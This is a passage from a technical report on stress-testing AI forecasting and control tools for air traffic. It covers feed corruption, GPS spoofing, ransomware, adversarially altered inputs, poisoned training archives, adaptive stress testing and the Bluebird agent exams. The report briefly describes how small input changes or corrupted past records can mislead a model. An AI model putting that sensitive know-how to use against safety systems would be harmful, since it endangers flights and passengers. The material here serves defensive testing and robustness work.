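| Feed | Where the information comes from | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Position broadcasts (ADS-B) | Each aircraft works out its position from satellites and broadcasts it by radio | None in the standard broadcasts |
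| Primary radar | A ground station measures the echo from an aircraft | Needs no message from the aircraft |
| Secondary radar | A ground station measures the position, and the aircraft replies with its identity and height | None for the reply |
| Multilateration | Several ground stations compare when the same aircraft signal reached them | None for the signal |
| Flight plans, weather, airport status | Airlines, weather offices and airports send them over ground networks | Varies; often depends on controlling who can connect |

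GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found weak authentication and encryption in the applications that pilots and the FAA use to exchange text messages. GAO warns that someone could send a fraudulent message cancelling a clearance, which might delay or endanger a flight.

Stronger authentication would prevent some false data from being accepted, but it only verifies the sender. If an aircraft receives fake satellite signals and broadcasts a wrong position, its signed message would still pass the check. Authentication also wouldn't have caught the flight plan that stopped the British air traffic software in August 2023, because that plan was genuine.

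### How bad data shows up in a forecast

Suppose 50 aircraft will enter a sector in the next hour, but it can handle only 45. A model with good data forecasts 50, and the flow manager acts. The table shows what the same model might forecast with four kinds of bad data. The numbers are invented.

| Problem | What has happened | Forecast | Why it is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A feed has lost 30% of the aircraft | 35 | It looks like a quiet hour |
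| Plausible but false data | Twelve aircraft appear to be heading for the next sector | 38 | The total for the two sectors is still right |
| Inputs altered to mislead the model | Someone has made small changes to many aircraft, chosen for their effect on the output | 44 | Every value is within its usual range |
| Corrupted training data | Today's data are right, but some past records were wrong | 40 | Checks on today's data find nothing |

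All four forecasts are below 45, so the manager sees no reason to restrict traffic, and the sector's controller may be overloaded. Bad data can also push a forecast too high, for example if false aircraft appear on the display. Managers would then hold flights needlessly.

Corrupted training data does the most damage in rare conditions, because the model has few other records of them. Suppose an archive of 10,000 hours includes 20 hours of severe storms in which delays averaged 60 minutes, but five of those 20 records wrongly show no delay. A decision tree that averages the 20 records will forecast 45 minutes in every later severe storm. Averaged over the whole archive, that error is less than two seconds. A backtest may also miss it if the test records come from the same faulty archive, so the team should check a sample of severe days against a separate source, such as the airlines' own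 records.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Jamming drowns out the signals from GPS and similar satellites. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air navigation providers, explains that aircraft systems generally detect jamming, but neither they nor air traffic systems automatically detect spoofing. The effects can last after an aircraft has left the affected area, because some equipment does not fully recover.

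IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Most of that rise came before 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, reported spoofing events increased by 193% and reported jamming events by 67% (Aviación al Día, *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report*, 2026).

Reports probably capture only a small fraction of spoofing incidents. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a count by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, which would make it about 300,000.

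The interference varies greatly by region. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025), it affected nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden between January and April 2025, including more than 27% of the region's flights in April. A model trained on recent Baltic traffic has therefore had many examples of interference in its data, while one trained on traffic further west probably has not. The interference has also been spreading west. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes a disruption on 9 November 2026. Later that month, *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026) reported jamming of 140 aircraft between Denmark and Britain, which is unusually far west.

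Most of these events have had little effect on service. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, describes a Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio, tried again from another direction and landed on time. A 2022 incident near Dallas was more disruptive, delaying more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*.

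The safety evidence is more worrying. CANSO describes an unnamed control region next to a conflict zone that collected 2,653 interference reports in 2024. In 513 cases, controllers had to give the crew headings because the aircraft could not navigate by itself. Fifty aircraft deviated from their clearances, nine of them by climbing unexpectedly. One of those climbs brought two aircraft closer together than the rules allow.

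Besides removing or falsifying aircraft positions, interference can reduce the number of flights a sector can handle, even if radar still supplies every position correctly. Text messaging between pilots and controllers can fail, so they have to talk by radio, and some aircraft no longer qualify for reduced spacing. A flow model with no input for interference will not account for this reduction.

Hours affected by interference are also hard to find in an archive. CANSO reports that official notices about interference have used 18 different codes worldwide, which makes automatic filtering ineffective. GAO found that the FAA could investigate incidents only after someone reported them, because it had no suitable real-time monitoring. EASA (2026) added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to its safety bulletin in July, which may make future reports more consistent. For older data, a team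 will probably have to identify affected hours from the position broadcasts, which include a measure of their accuracy.

### The attack on Collins Aerospace

Late on Friday 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled MUSE, a system from the US company Collins Aerospace. Airlines use MUSE to share check-in desks and kiosks and to manage baggage, according to Computer Weekly. Staff at Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin airports had to switch to manual procedures.

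The same failure affected airports very differently. Bloomberg Government's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025) reported on the Sunday that Heathrow was operating "the vast majority of flights". Brussels cancelled half of its flights that day, according to DW. Verdict (2025) reports that Brussels also cancelled 60 flights for Monday and asked for a 50% cut in capacity. A model with only a yes/no input for whether MUSE was working could not have predicted both outcomes.

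MUSE handled passengers and bags, so radar, position broadcasts and flight plans did not depend on it, but the departure times in those plans would have become unreliable. If 30 flights planned to leave Brussels in an hour and only 15 had boarded in time, a demand model would have forecast twice as many departures as there were. Managers might have held other flights to make room for aircraft that were still at the gate. An hour or two later, the late flights could have added to a sector's normal traffic.

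The forecast should have improved once airlines cancelled flights in advance, because those flights would have disappeared from the demand data. A team that tests a model on this attack should therefore score the first hours separately from the days of planned cancellations. To improve the forecast in those first hours, developers could compare how many flights have left their stands with how many should have, and lower the departure forecast when the gap grows. This check works whether the cause is ransomware, a strike or snow, but it needs perhaps half an hour of late departures to detect a problem.

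### The AeroSense corruption tests

Wang and colleagues tested AeroSense, their 15-minute forecasting model for two regions around an airport, on missing and noisy data. They trained it on clean data and corrupted only the 22,490 test samples. In one experiment they deleted 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the aircraft at random. In the other they kept every aircraft but added random errors to 8 of the 18 numbers describing each one. The largest errors were typically a fifth of a number's normal spread.

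Errors grew as the corruption increased, but AeroSense was more robust than two other models that also take a set of individual aircraft as input. Missing aircraft inside the two regions reduced accuracy much more than missing aircraft around them. Wang and colleagues describe these as controlled stress tests and do not claim that they simulate particular surveillance failures.

Even the mildest deletion was far outside the model's training data. The original records, which combine secondary radar with position broadcasts, lacked only 0.0381% of observations, and no gap lasted longer than 12 seconds. The researchers filled each gap with the aircraft's last known state. This works well for short gaps, since an aircraft flying at 480 knots moves only 1.6 nautical miles in 12 seconds. In a ten-minute outage, it would move 80 nautical miles while the model still received its old position. The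 deletion test does not cover that case, because it removes deleted aircraft from the input.

Losing aircraft from the input should lower AeroSense's forecast, because the model adds up a contribution from each aircraft. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sum with an average, the mean error in the busier region rose from 1.4 aircraft to 3.9, so the number of aircraft in the input clearly matters. In a trial on live data, they set a warning at 50 aircraft for that region. If 55 aircraft were coming and a feed had lost 20% of them, a proportional fall would bring the forecast down to 44, too low to trigger the warning. A team that repeats the test should report how many such warnings disappear, as well as the average error.

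The noise experiment probably understates the effect of spoofing, because random errors partly cancel when a model combines many aircraft. If 100 aircraft each have an independent position error of about one mile, the error in their average position is only about a tenth of a mile. But spoofing can shift many aircraft in an area the same way. If it shifts all 100 by one mile in the same direction, their average position is also off by one mile, and including more aircraft with the same error doesn't reduce it.

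The second reason is that the experiment may not have corrupted every input that spoofing would affect. The eight inputs that received noise appear to be the aircraft's position, its motion and two autopilot settings. The model also uses each aircraft's distance from the two regions, whether it is inside them and whether it is heading towards them. Developers calculate these values from the position and motion, and some of them were among the most influential inputs. If the experiment left them correct, the model could still use them to get the right answer. Real spoofing would make them wrong too, so testers should corrupt the raw positions first and then recalculate everything that depends on them.

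Another of their experiments is closer to losing a neighbouring centre's feed. Using all the surrounding traffic that the local authority could see, rather than only traffic within 100 km, cut the error in the busier region by 32.9%, so leaving out the more distant aircraft raised it by about half. If the researchers retrained the model for each distance, as is usual in such comparisons, a sudden loss during operations could raise the error further.

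### Tests with deliberately altered data

An attacker might target a model's weak points, which random faults would hit only by chance. *DTP-Attack* (2026), a study of road vehicles, describes how small changes to the input can make a model mispredict the movements of nearby traffic while it seems to work normally. It's unclear how far this applies to flow forecasts, which combine data from many aircraft, so changing the data for any one of them may have less effect.

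Much of the work in aviation concerns detection. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) built two neural networks to detect tampered position broadcasts. They trained the networks first on genuine messages, then on labelled examples that included tampered ones. This approach outperformed existing methods, especially on subtle attacks that gradually distort the traffic picture. They also tested the networks on kinds of attack missing from the training data, a well-known weakness of such detectors, and found that one network could generalise to them.

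That network took 7.26 seconds to give a result. Secondary radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds, so the result would arrive before a slow radar's next update but after a fast one's. The delay could matter to a controller separating two aircraft, but it hardly matters to a flow manager planning an hour ahead.

| Test | What it resembles | What a coordinated attack could add |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: aircraft deleted at random | Scattered reception faults | Every aircraft in one area disappears at once, for an hour or more |
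| Wang and colleagues: random noise | Ordinary measurement error | Many aircraft shift in the same direction |
| Ngamboé and colleagues: tampered broadcasts | A deliberate attack on one feed | Radar or flight plans fail at the same time |

None of these tests covers several feeds failing together. A team can add such a test without knowing about attack methods, because only the effect on the data matters. It could freeze all the positions from one centre, delay that centre's flight plans by 30 minutes and leave the weather feed working, then count how many overloaded sectors the forecast misses. Testing each failure alone first would show whether the combination is worse than the separate effects suggest. It often will be, since the model may rely on flight plans to make up for missing positions.

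### Cross-checking sensors

The most direct defence against false positions is to compare them with those from another sensor. If a broadcast puts an aircraft 20 nautical miles from where radar shows it, at least one is wrong. The comparison has to happen before the software merges the sources into a single track, as it did in the AeroSense data, because a model that receives only the merged track cannot detect the disagreement.

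Sensors that look independent may share a weakness. CANSO points out that most multilateration systems use satellite time to synchronise their ground stations, so jamming or spoofing can disable them or make them inaccurate. Some radars also use satellite time to timestamp their data, and their tracks can disappear when the clock fails. Such radar failures seem uncommon, since only one of the 2,653 reports from the region near the conflict zone concerned radar. A pilot's spoken position report is not an independent check either if the pilot reads it from a display that uses the same spoofed signal.

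A shared network creates the same problem. Suppose a centre receives broadcasts, radar and multilateration, and each of the three fails by itself 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would be down together for 0.01³ of the time, or one hour in about 114 years. Now suppose all three reach the centre through one network that fails 0.1% of the time. With *p* for the failure rate of each feed and *q* for that of the network, the chance of losing all three is

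$$P = q + (1 - q)\,p^3 = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.001$$

With all three feeds on one network, they would be down together for almost nine hours a year, about 1,000 times as long as if they failed independently. Adding a fourth feed on the same network would make practically no difference. Moving one of the three to a separate, equally reliable network would cut the time to about six minutes a year, as long as the two networks share no cable, power supply or contractor. The US network failure of November 2026 shows that a network outage can affect many centres at once.

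The centre will notice if all three feeds stop. But if the network delivers old data without marking it as old, the three feeds will agree and the cross-check will pass. Each sensor should therefore timestamp its own data, using a clock that does not depend entirely on satellites.

### Physical plausibility checks

Software can also reject physically impossible data. If an aircraft's reported position jumps 60 nautical miles between updates four seconds apart, the aircraft would have to be flying at 54,000 knots. A speed check catches this without a second sensor.

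Gradual errors are much harder to catch, because each step looks like normal flight. CANSO recommends comparing an aircraft's position with its planned track, which can reveal a slow drift once it is large enough. But aircraft also leave their planned tracks to avoid storms, so a tight limit on deviation will produce many false alarms on stormy days, when managers are busy.

A plausibility check can also discard correct data. In April 2024 a false ground warning made a crew abandon an approach at 1,800 feet in good weather and climb without clearance to 6,500 feet, although the published missed approach procedure only went up to 2,000 feet. A filter that removed unusual climbs might have deleted the data for this aircraft, the most important one in the area. Software should mark suspicious data and keep it, so that a controller can still see the aircraft and a flow model can give the data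 less weight.

### Separating networks

Separating the flow model from the operational systems limits how far an intruder can get. If the model runs on its own network and can only read from those systems, someone who breaks into its server should be unable to change what controllers see. The separation must also cover the training archive, since anyone who can edit the archive can affect every later version of the model.

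It does not protect against jamming, because the false or missing signal arrives by radio through the normal receiver. It also depends on suppliers and routine maintenance. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, summarises an April audit of the FAA's 45 high-impact systems, which found outdated security standards and known weaknesses that the agency was failing to track and fix. The FAA promised to carry out the auditors' recommendations by the end of December.

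Many organisations now add a "zero-trust" approach, which verifies each user and device even inside the network. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* reports GAO's concern that the FAA was not applying this approach in all its environments, apparently leaving out research and development. This gap matters for learned models because developers often build and train them in research systems before anyone connects them to live traffic.

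### Refusing to advise when too much is missing

When a feed loses too many aircraft, the safest output may be no advice. The team can set a limit on missing aircraft by deleting some from test data and measuring the model's error. In the busier region, AeroSense had an average error of 1.4 aircraft with clean data, compared with 4.2 for repeating the latest traffic count. If deleting a certain share of aircraft raises the model's error to 4.2, the model is no better than repeating the count, so the limit should be well below that share. The tests used to set the limit should remove whole areas, since deleting aircraft at random is probably too easy a test.

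The software also needs an expected aircraft count to detect missing data. It can compare the positions with the flight plans, but if both feeds have stopped, 20 aircraft out of an expected 20 looks complete. An independent count, such as the number of aircraft each sector's controller is handling, would expose the error. A region-wide limit on missing aircraft can also hide a local failure, because losing data on all 15 aircraft in one sector affects only 5% of a regional total of 300. The limit should therefore apply to each sector separately.

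Refusing to give advice works poorly as a defence against false data, because no data are missing to trigger the refusal. The software can count disagreements between sensors instead, but a strict limit would be impractical in some places. If it withdrew advice whenever interference affected 10% of flights, it might have been off for much of April 2025 around the Baltic, where an average of over 27% of flights were affected. Managers there would need a model that can work from radar alone, with its own tests and limits. A refusal rule also lets anyone who can jam enough aircraft switch the software off, so the centre must be able to manage traffic safely without it.

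## Constructing crises that have not happened

Replays cover only the crises on record, and even ten of them are weak evidence of how a model will handle the next one, especially since engineers usually repair whatever failed. A stress test runs the model on constructed conditions harsher than those on record. It can cover far more situations, but nobody knows what would have happened in them, so the results depend on the assumptions used to construct the conditions.

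### Altering and combining past days

The easiest method is to take a real day and change one thing. A tester might keep all the flight plans from a busy Friday in July and halve the capacity of one sector from 14:00. It is better to start from the flights that airlines planned than from the recorded traffic, which already reflects what managers did that day. Any inputs that depend on the change must also be updated. If the tester closes a runway but leaves the old landing rate in place, the model receives contradictory inputs that would occur only if a data feed had also failed.

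The tester can then make the disruption worse in steps. Suppose a reroute adviser gives sound advice with capacity at 70%, 60% and 50% of the usual value, and first overfills a sector at 40%. If the scope statement says to switch the adviser off below 70%, that limit leaves some margin. There is no recorded outcome, but the tester can score the advice as in a replay, by comparing the number of flights in each sector with its capacity.

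Disruptions that cause no queue separately can cause one together. Suppose a sector can handle 50 flights an hour and 40 are expected. An equipment fault that lowers capacity to 42 causes no queue, and neither does a closure in a neighboring sector that raises demand to 48. If both happen, the queue grows by six flights an hour, and after five hours 30 flights are waiting.

Twenty kinds of disruption form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before the tester varies their timing and severity. Many of these combinations are too improbable to matter, but a tester can easily dismiss too many by treating disruptions as independent. If two disruptions each occur on one day in 100 and are independent, they coincide about once in 27 years. If one makes the other ten times more likely, as a storm might make a staff shortage more likely, they coincide about once in three years.

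### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing hands the choice of disturbances to a search program. The team supplies a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance, and the program looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the objective as

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

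Here *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the disturbance at that step, *T* is the last step, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures.

The search looks for likely failures because almost any system fails under extreme enough conditions. Suppose an adviser fails when a centre loses all its data, a 1 in 10,000 event, and also when a storm, a staff shortage and a late data feed coincide. If those three are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of the combination is 1 in 1,000. The team should deal with the combination first because it is ten times as likely as the data loss, even though each part of it looks ordinary.

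The program learns by reinforcement, with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The bonus *R*_E has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss. The distance *d* measures how close a run came to failure. Most early runs end safely, and without *d* the program would have no basis for choosing which of them to develop.

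Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs the simulation thousands of times and stores the disturbances it has tried as branches of a tree. It returns most often to branches with high rewards, sometimes explores branches it has rarely tried, and completes each new branch with random disturbances. The search controls the simulator only through the seed of the simulator's random number generator, and can return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. A team can therefore test a supplier's software without access to its internal workings.

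The method's best-known use was on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the FAA was then developing to replace the one on airliners. Such a system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran one search from each of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and 18 searches found a failure. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches did. Ordinary random simulation found no failures in the two-aircraft cases when given the same computing time.

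The program was steering the aircraft towards trouble, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X failed in about 0.017%. The searches were useful because they produced specific cases to examine. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

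Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 runs, and the older system alone failed in 39. The results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, which the US standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Before replacing a model with a new version, a flow management team could use the same comparison to look for crises that only the new version handles badly.

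Later work applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and took less computational effort. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) tested the onboard software that predicts an aircraft's path. One failure it found was a predicted turn that extended about three nautical miles past its intended end. There seem to be no published applications to air traffic flow management.

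The method could be used to test a reroute adviser. Failure could mean that a sector is more than 10% over capacity for 15 minutes after managers accept the adviser's advice, and the distance to failure, *d*, could be the number of additional flights needed to reach that point. A search for service problems, with failure defined by cancellations, should run separately from this safety search. Long delays are much easier to cause than overloaded sectors, so a combined search would probably return little besides long delays.

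The probabilities need more care here than they did for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, given the state of the simulation. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of cutting a sector's capacity in any hour. If the simulator treats the hours as independent, a four-hour storm has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a storm, once begun, has an 80% chance of continuing each hour, the probability is about 1 in 20. The state therefore has to include whether a storm is under way, or the search will miss the long disruptions that do the most damage.

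A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The probability of the most likely failure scenario also does not give the total risk, because a thousand unlikely scenarios can together be more probable than a single likely one.

### The Southwest Airlines breakdown

Traffic records show late and cancelled flights but often not the shortages that caused them. A simulator needs values for those shortages, and a study of Southwest Airlines tried to infer them from a single breakdown.

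Southwest cancelled more than 16,000 flights between 21 and 30 December 2022. The trouble began in Denver in severe winter weather, and by 24 December the share of flights cancelled had risen from under 5% to over 50%. From 25 December the airline's dispatchers cancelled flights in advance and moved crews between airports to reset the network. Cancellations peaked at 77% before operations returned almost to normal on 30 December. The breakdown affected more than two million passengers, and Southwest lost more than $750 million and later paid a $140 million government penalty. These figures all measure service and don't measure the separation of aircraft.

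Everyone agrees that the weather mattered, but explanations differ on why the disruption spread. Southwest's own report pointed to a lack of de-icing equipment at key airports, and the pilots' union blamed poor crew management. Press reports stressed that the airline's aircraft hop from city to city instead of returning to a hub.

*Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began with a simple simulator of the airline's network that works through the schedule in 15-minute steps. Each flight needs an available aircraft, queues for the runway, flies for a random time and queues again to land. The aircraft then needs a minimum time on the ground before it can leave again. When an airport runs short of aircraft, the simulator delays flights and cancels more of them.

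The schedule, *y*, and the actual departure and arrival times, *x*, are public. The hidden quantities, *z*, include the average runway delay at each airport and the number of aircraft there each morning. The researchers wanted to infer *z* from *x* and *y*. Several combinations of hidden values may fit the same data, so the answer has to be a probability distribution.

They represented that distribution with a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes random numbers from a bell curve into samples from a more complicated distribution. Every step is reversible, so the software can also calculate how probable any particular *z* is. Training adjusts the flow *q* to raise

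$$E_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(x, z; y) - \log q(z)\big]$$

The first term is high when the hidden values explain the recorded flights well. The second is high when the flow spreads probability over a wide range of hidden values, which discourages it from concentrating on one explanation when others fit almost as well.

A flexible network trained on only a few crisis days tends to memorise their incidental details. One existing remedy keeps the crisis estimate close to the estimate for normal days, but researchers have to guess how close. Dawson and colleagues avoid much of that guesswork with a method they call CalNF. They draw five random samples of the crisis days, allowing repeats, so that most samples leave out at least one day. A single network learns from all five samples and from the normal days, with a label to distinguish them. The label is all zeros for normal days and has a 1 in a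 different place for each crisis sample. Training penalises differences between the network's five crisis estimates.

Training also adjusts the label to best fit all the crisis days together, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The label has only five numbers, which leaves little room to memorise noise, and the network still uses what it learned from normal days. The method assumes that a crisis shares some structure with normal operations, and it may not help if they share little.

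For the first four days of the breakdown, CalNF's results fit the accounts of the weather. Runway delays rose at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at Las Vegas. In CalNF's results, the distribution of aircraft was normal on the first morning, but a growing shortage then developed at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Midway first.

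This is a plausible account of how the disruption spread, but the evidence for it is thin. Southwest does not publish where its aircraft are each morning, so the researchers could not compare the inferred shortages with real counts. The simulator also does not model crews. A flight cancelled for lack of a pilot looks the same in the public records as one cancelled for lack of an aircraft, so some of the apparent aircraft shortage may have been a crew shortage. The study therefore cannot show whether the pilots' union was right.

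The researchers tested the method on days held out of training, using a smaller version with four airports and no cancellations. They trained it on nine normal days and four crisis days, then scored it on four more days from the same breakdown. CalNF scored −2.11 and the best alternatives scored −2.23, where higher is better. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. CalNF had a clearer lead on a drone problem, where it learned from one failed flight and ten normal ones. For air traffic, the "single failure" in the paper's title means one breakdown lasting several days.

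A fitted model of this kind can also generate new crises. The team draws hidden values from the crisis distribution and runs them through the simulator with next month's schedule to simulate a disrupted day that never happened. Dawson and colleagues suggest using such days to test recovery plans but leave that for future work. All the generated days would be variations on one winter storm, and the method does not estimate how often such a storm will occur.

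Other generators have a similar limit. A generator fitted to ordinary traffic will mostly produce ordinary traffic, and when pushed beyond it may produce days that could not occur, so it is important that experts review the results. *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026), a survey, recommends using generators to create more examples of rare events such as runway incursions, with expert review and a measure of how wide a range of situations the scenarios cover.

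### Digital twins and Project Bluebird

A digital twin is a detailed simulation of a particular real system, which its operators can update with data from that system. The most developed one for testing AI in air traffic control comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of the 32 sectors run by the London Area Control Centre, built from records of more than 20 million flights.

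A tester chooses which sectors to simulate, and an AI agent or a person controls the aircraft in them. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. This keeps the surrounding traffic realistic, but those aircraft will not react if the agent does something the original controllers did not.

The twin simulates aircraft using EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, with added variation in speed, thrust and drag learned from past flights. For Boeing 737-800s descending during one week of July 2019, its best single prediction had a 27% smaller error in airspeed and a 44% smaller error in rate of descent than the standard model.

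The twin simulates the whole London area at about ten times real speed and a single sector at about 50 times. At those speeds, an adaptive stress test with 2,000 runs of a three-hour scenario would take about 25 days for the whole area or five days for one sector, unless the team ran many copies at once.

The scenario tools are less mature for crises. They can vary traffic density, weather and the angles at which aircraft conflict, and a language model can turn a written description into a scenario. But Pepper and colleagues say that radio failures, cabin decompressions and aircraft straying into controlled airspace still need manual set-up. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what evidence would show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but does not yet claim to have shown this.

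The project tested AI agents against the standards that NATS applies to trainee controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course, in which trainees control traffic in a fictional sector. Developers could use about 30 practice exercises but could not see the exam exercises. Instructors watched each agent control traffic in three half-hour exams and wrote reports, and a separate assessor gave the final grades. The test did not cover radio communication or attitude to training, which count for human trainees.

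| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Neither agent is a learned model. Hawk follows rules that developers wrote with the help of controllers, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. The project has also built agents with reinforcement learning, but they did not take part in these two rounds. A trainee must pass every area to pass the assessment, so neither agent has passed it.

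Counting separation losses is not enough to assess safety. Neither agent let aircraft get too close in the exercises, so an automatic test that counted only actual losses would have given Hawk full marks. Instructors still marked both agents down on safety, because controllers learn to give instructions that stay safe even if a pilot responds late or the controller says nothing more. Hawk's report listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this sense.

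According to an account published by CANSO, one agent initially failed because it lacked processing power. Hawk improved because its rules were changed after instructors explained what was wrong with its planning. Both rounds appear to have used the same three exams, so the August grades may partly reflect corrections to known mistakes. New exams would be a stronger test.

Human marking is also somewhat noisy. When at least seven instructors independently scored the same 19 runs, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, far above chance but well short of full agreement. They agreed about as well on the agents as on human trainees. A team that borrows this approach should have several people mark each run.

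According to Aerospace America, a Bluebird agent has also controlled recorded traffic in a real sector over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The project planned live trials for 2026, in which an agent would issue instructions for current traffic but nobody would act on them. No results from these trials seem to have appeared. NATS (2026) also reported using the technology in autumn 2025 to assess applicants for controller training.

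### What the builders left out

The main objection to all these methods is that a simulator contains only what its builders thought of. Before August 2023, a British test team would have had little reason to simulate a flight plan with two waypoints of the same name. A search program has the same limit, because it can choose only from the list of disturbances it is given.

A partial answer is to simulate effects instead of causes. A tester who knows nothing about waypoints can still reproduce part of what happened in Britain by cutting a centre's capacity by 80% without warning. This works for a flow model because very different causes appear in its inputs as the same few changes in capacity, demand, routes and data. The method captures details less well. In Britain, for example, capacity was limited by how fast staff could type, and that limit would have changed during the day as they got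 tired or help arrived.

People's behaviour in a crisis is the hardest part to simulate. In the ACAS X tests, simulated pilots always obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds. The simulator also left out the early warnings that real pilots get about nearby traffic, so some of the violent manoeuvres it produced were even less likely in reality than its probabilities implied. The Southwest case study covers only the first four days, before dispatchers began resetting the network by hand. Such improvisation can rescue a bad plan or overload a sector that looked safe, so leaving it out can bias a test in either direction.

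Testing the simulator against past crises gives some protection. The team feeds it the schedule and capacity limits from a real crisis, preferably one that nobody used to tune it, and compares the simulated delays with the recorded ones. A large mismatch shows that the simulator is missing something. A good match is weaker evidence, because a simulator can reproduce the delays while getting their cause wrong. This would be true of the Southwest model if missing crews had caused the disruption it attributes to missing aircraft. The team should also compare intermediate quantities, such as how many aircraft were at each airport at noon, if an airline will share them.

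Exercises with real staff can reveal behaviour missing from the simulator. The Bluebird twin already lets controllers work alongside an agent, and flow managers and dispatchers could take part similarly, as some do in ash exercises. If a manager in an exercise phones a neighbouring centre and arranges an unofficial route, developers can add that response to later simulations. Staff time limits these exercises to perhaps a few dozen runs a year, so the team should use them to test the worst cases from the automatic search.

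Outside scenario writers can think of disruptions that the developers missed. The Bluebird exams are a partial example. Training specialists wrote them for people, and the project kept them hidden from the agents, but NATS is also a partner in the project. For a flow model, the writers could include dispatchers, network engineers and managers from another country, and the developers should not see the scenarios before the test.

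Two such teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 kinds, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team has listed half of the first team's failures. If it has also listed about half of all the others, its 15 are half of the total, so the total is about 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if the teams share training and habits, because they will tend to overlook the same things.

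Some of the outside scenarios will be impossible to run because the simulator cannot represent them. The team should keep a list of these and decide for each one whether to extend the simulator, rehearse the scenario with staff, or plan to switch the model off if it happens.

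## Limiting the harm when the model is wrong

Even together, replays, exercises and automatic searches will miss some crises, so the team also has to limit the harm a wrong forecast can do. It can make plans that still work when the forecast is somewhat wrong, and run monitors that warn staff when conditions differ from those in the model's training data. It also needs a simpler fallback procedure that works without the model.

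### Planning for a range of forecasts

Managers setting up a ground delay programme must decide how many flights to release before they know how many the destination airport can land. Stochastic planning treats the forecast probability of each landing capacity as correct and picks the plan with the lowest expected cost.

Distributionally robust optimisation allows for errors in those probabilities. It considers every probability distribution close to the forecast and picks the plan whose worst expected cost is lowest:

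$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q:\ W(\hat P,\,Q)\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ E_{\xi\sim Q}\big[\text{cost}(x,\xi)\big]$$

Here *x* is the plan, *P̂* is the forecast distribution, *Q* is an alternative to it and ξ is the capacity that actually occurs. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The radius ε is the largest distance allowed between *Q* and *P̂*. If ε is zero, *Q* must equal *P̂* and the method becomes stochastic planning.

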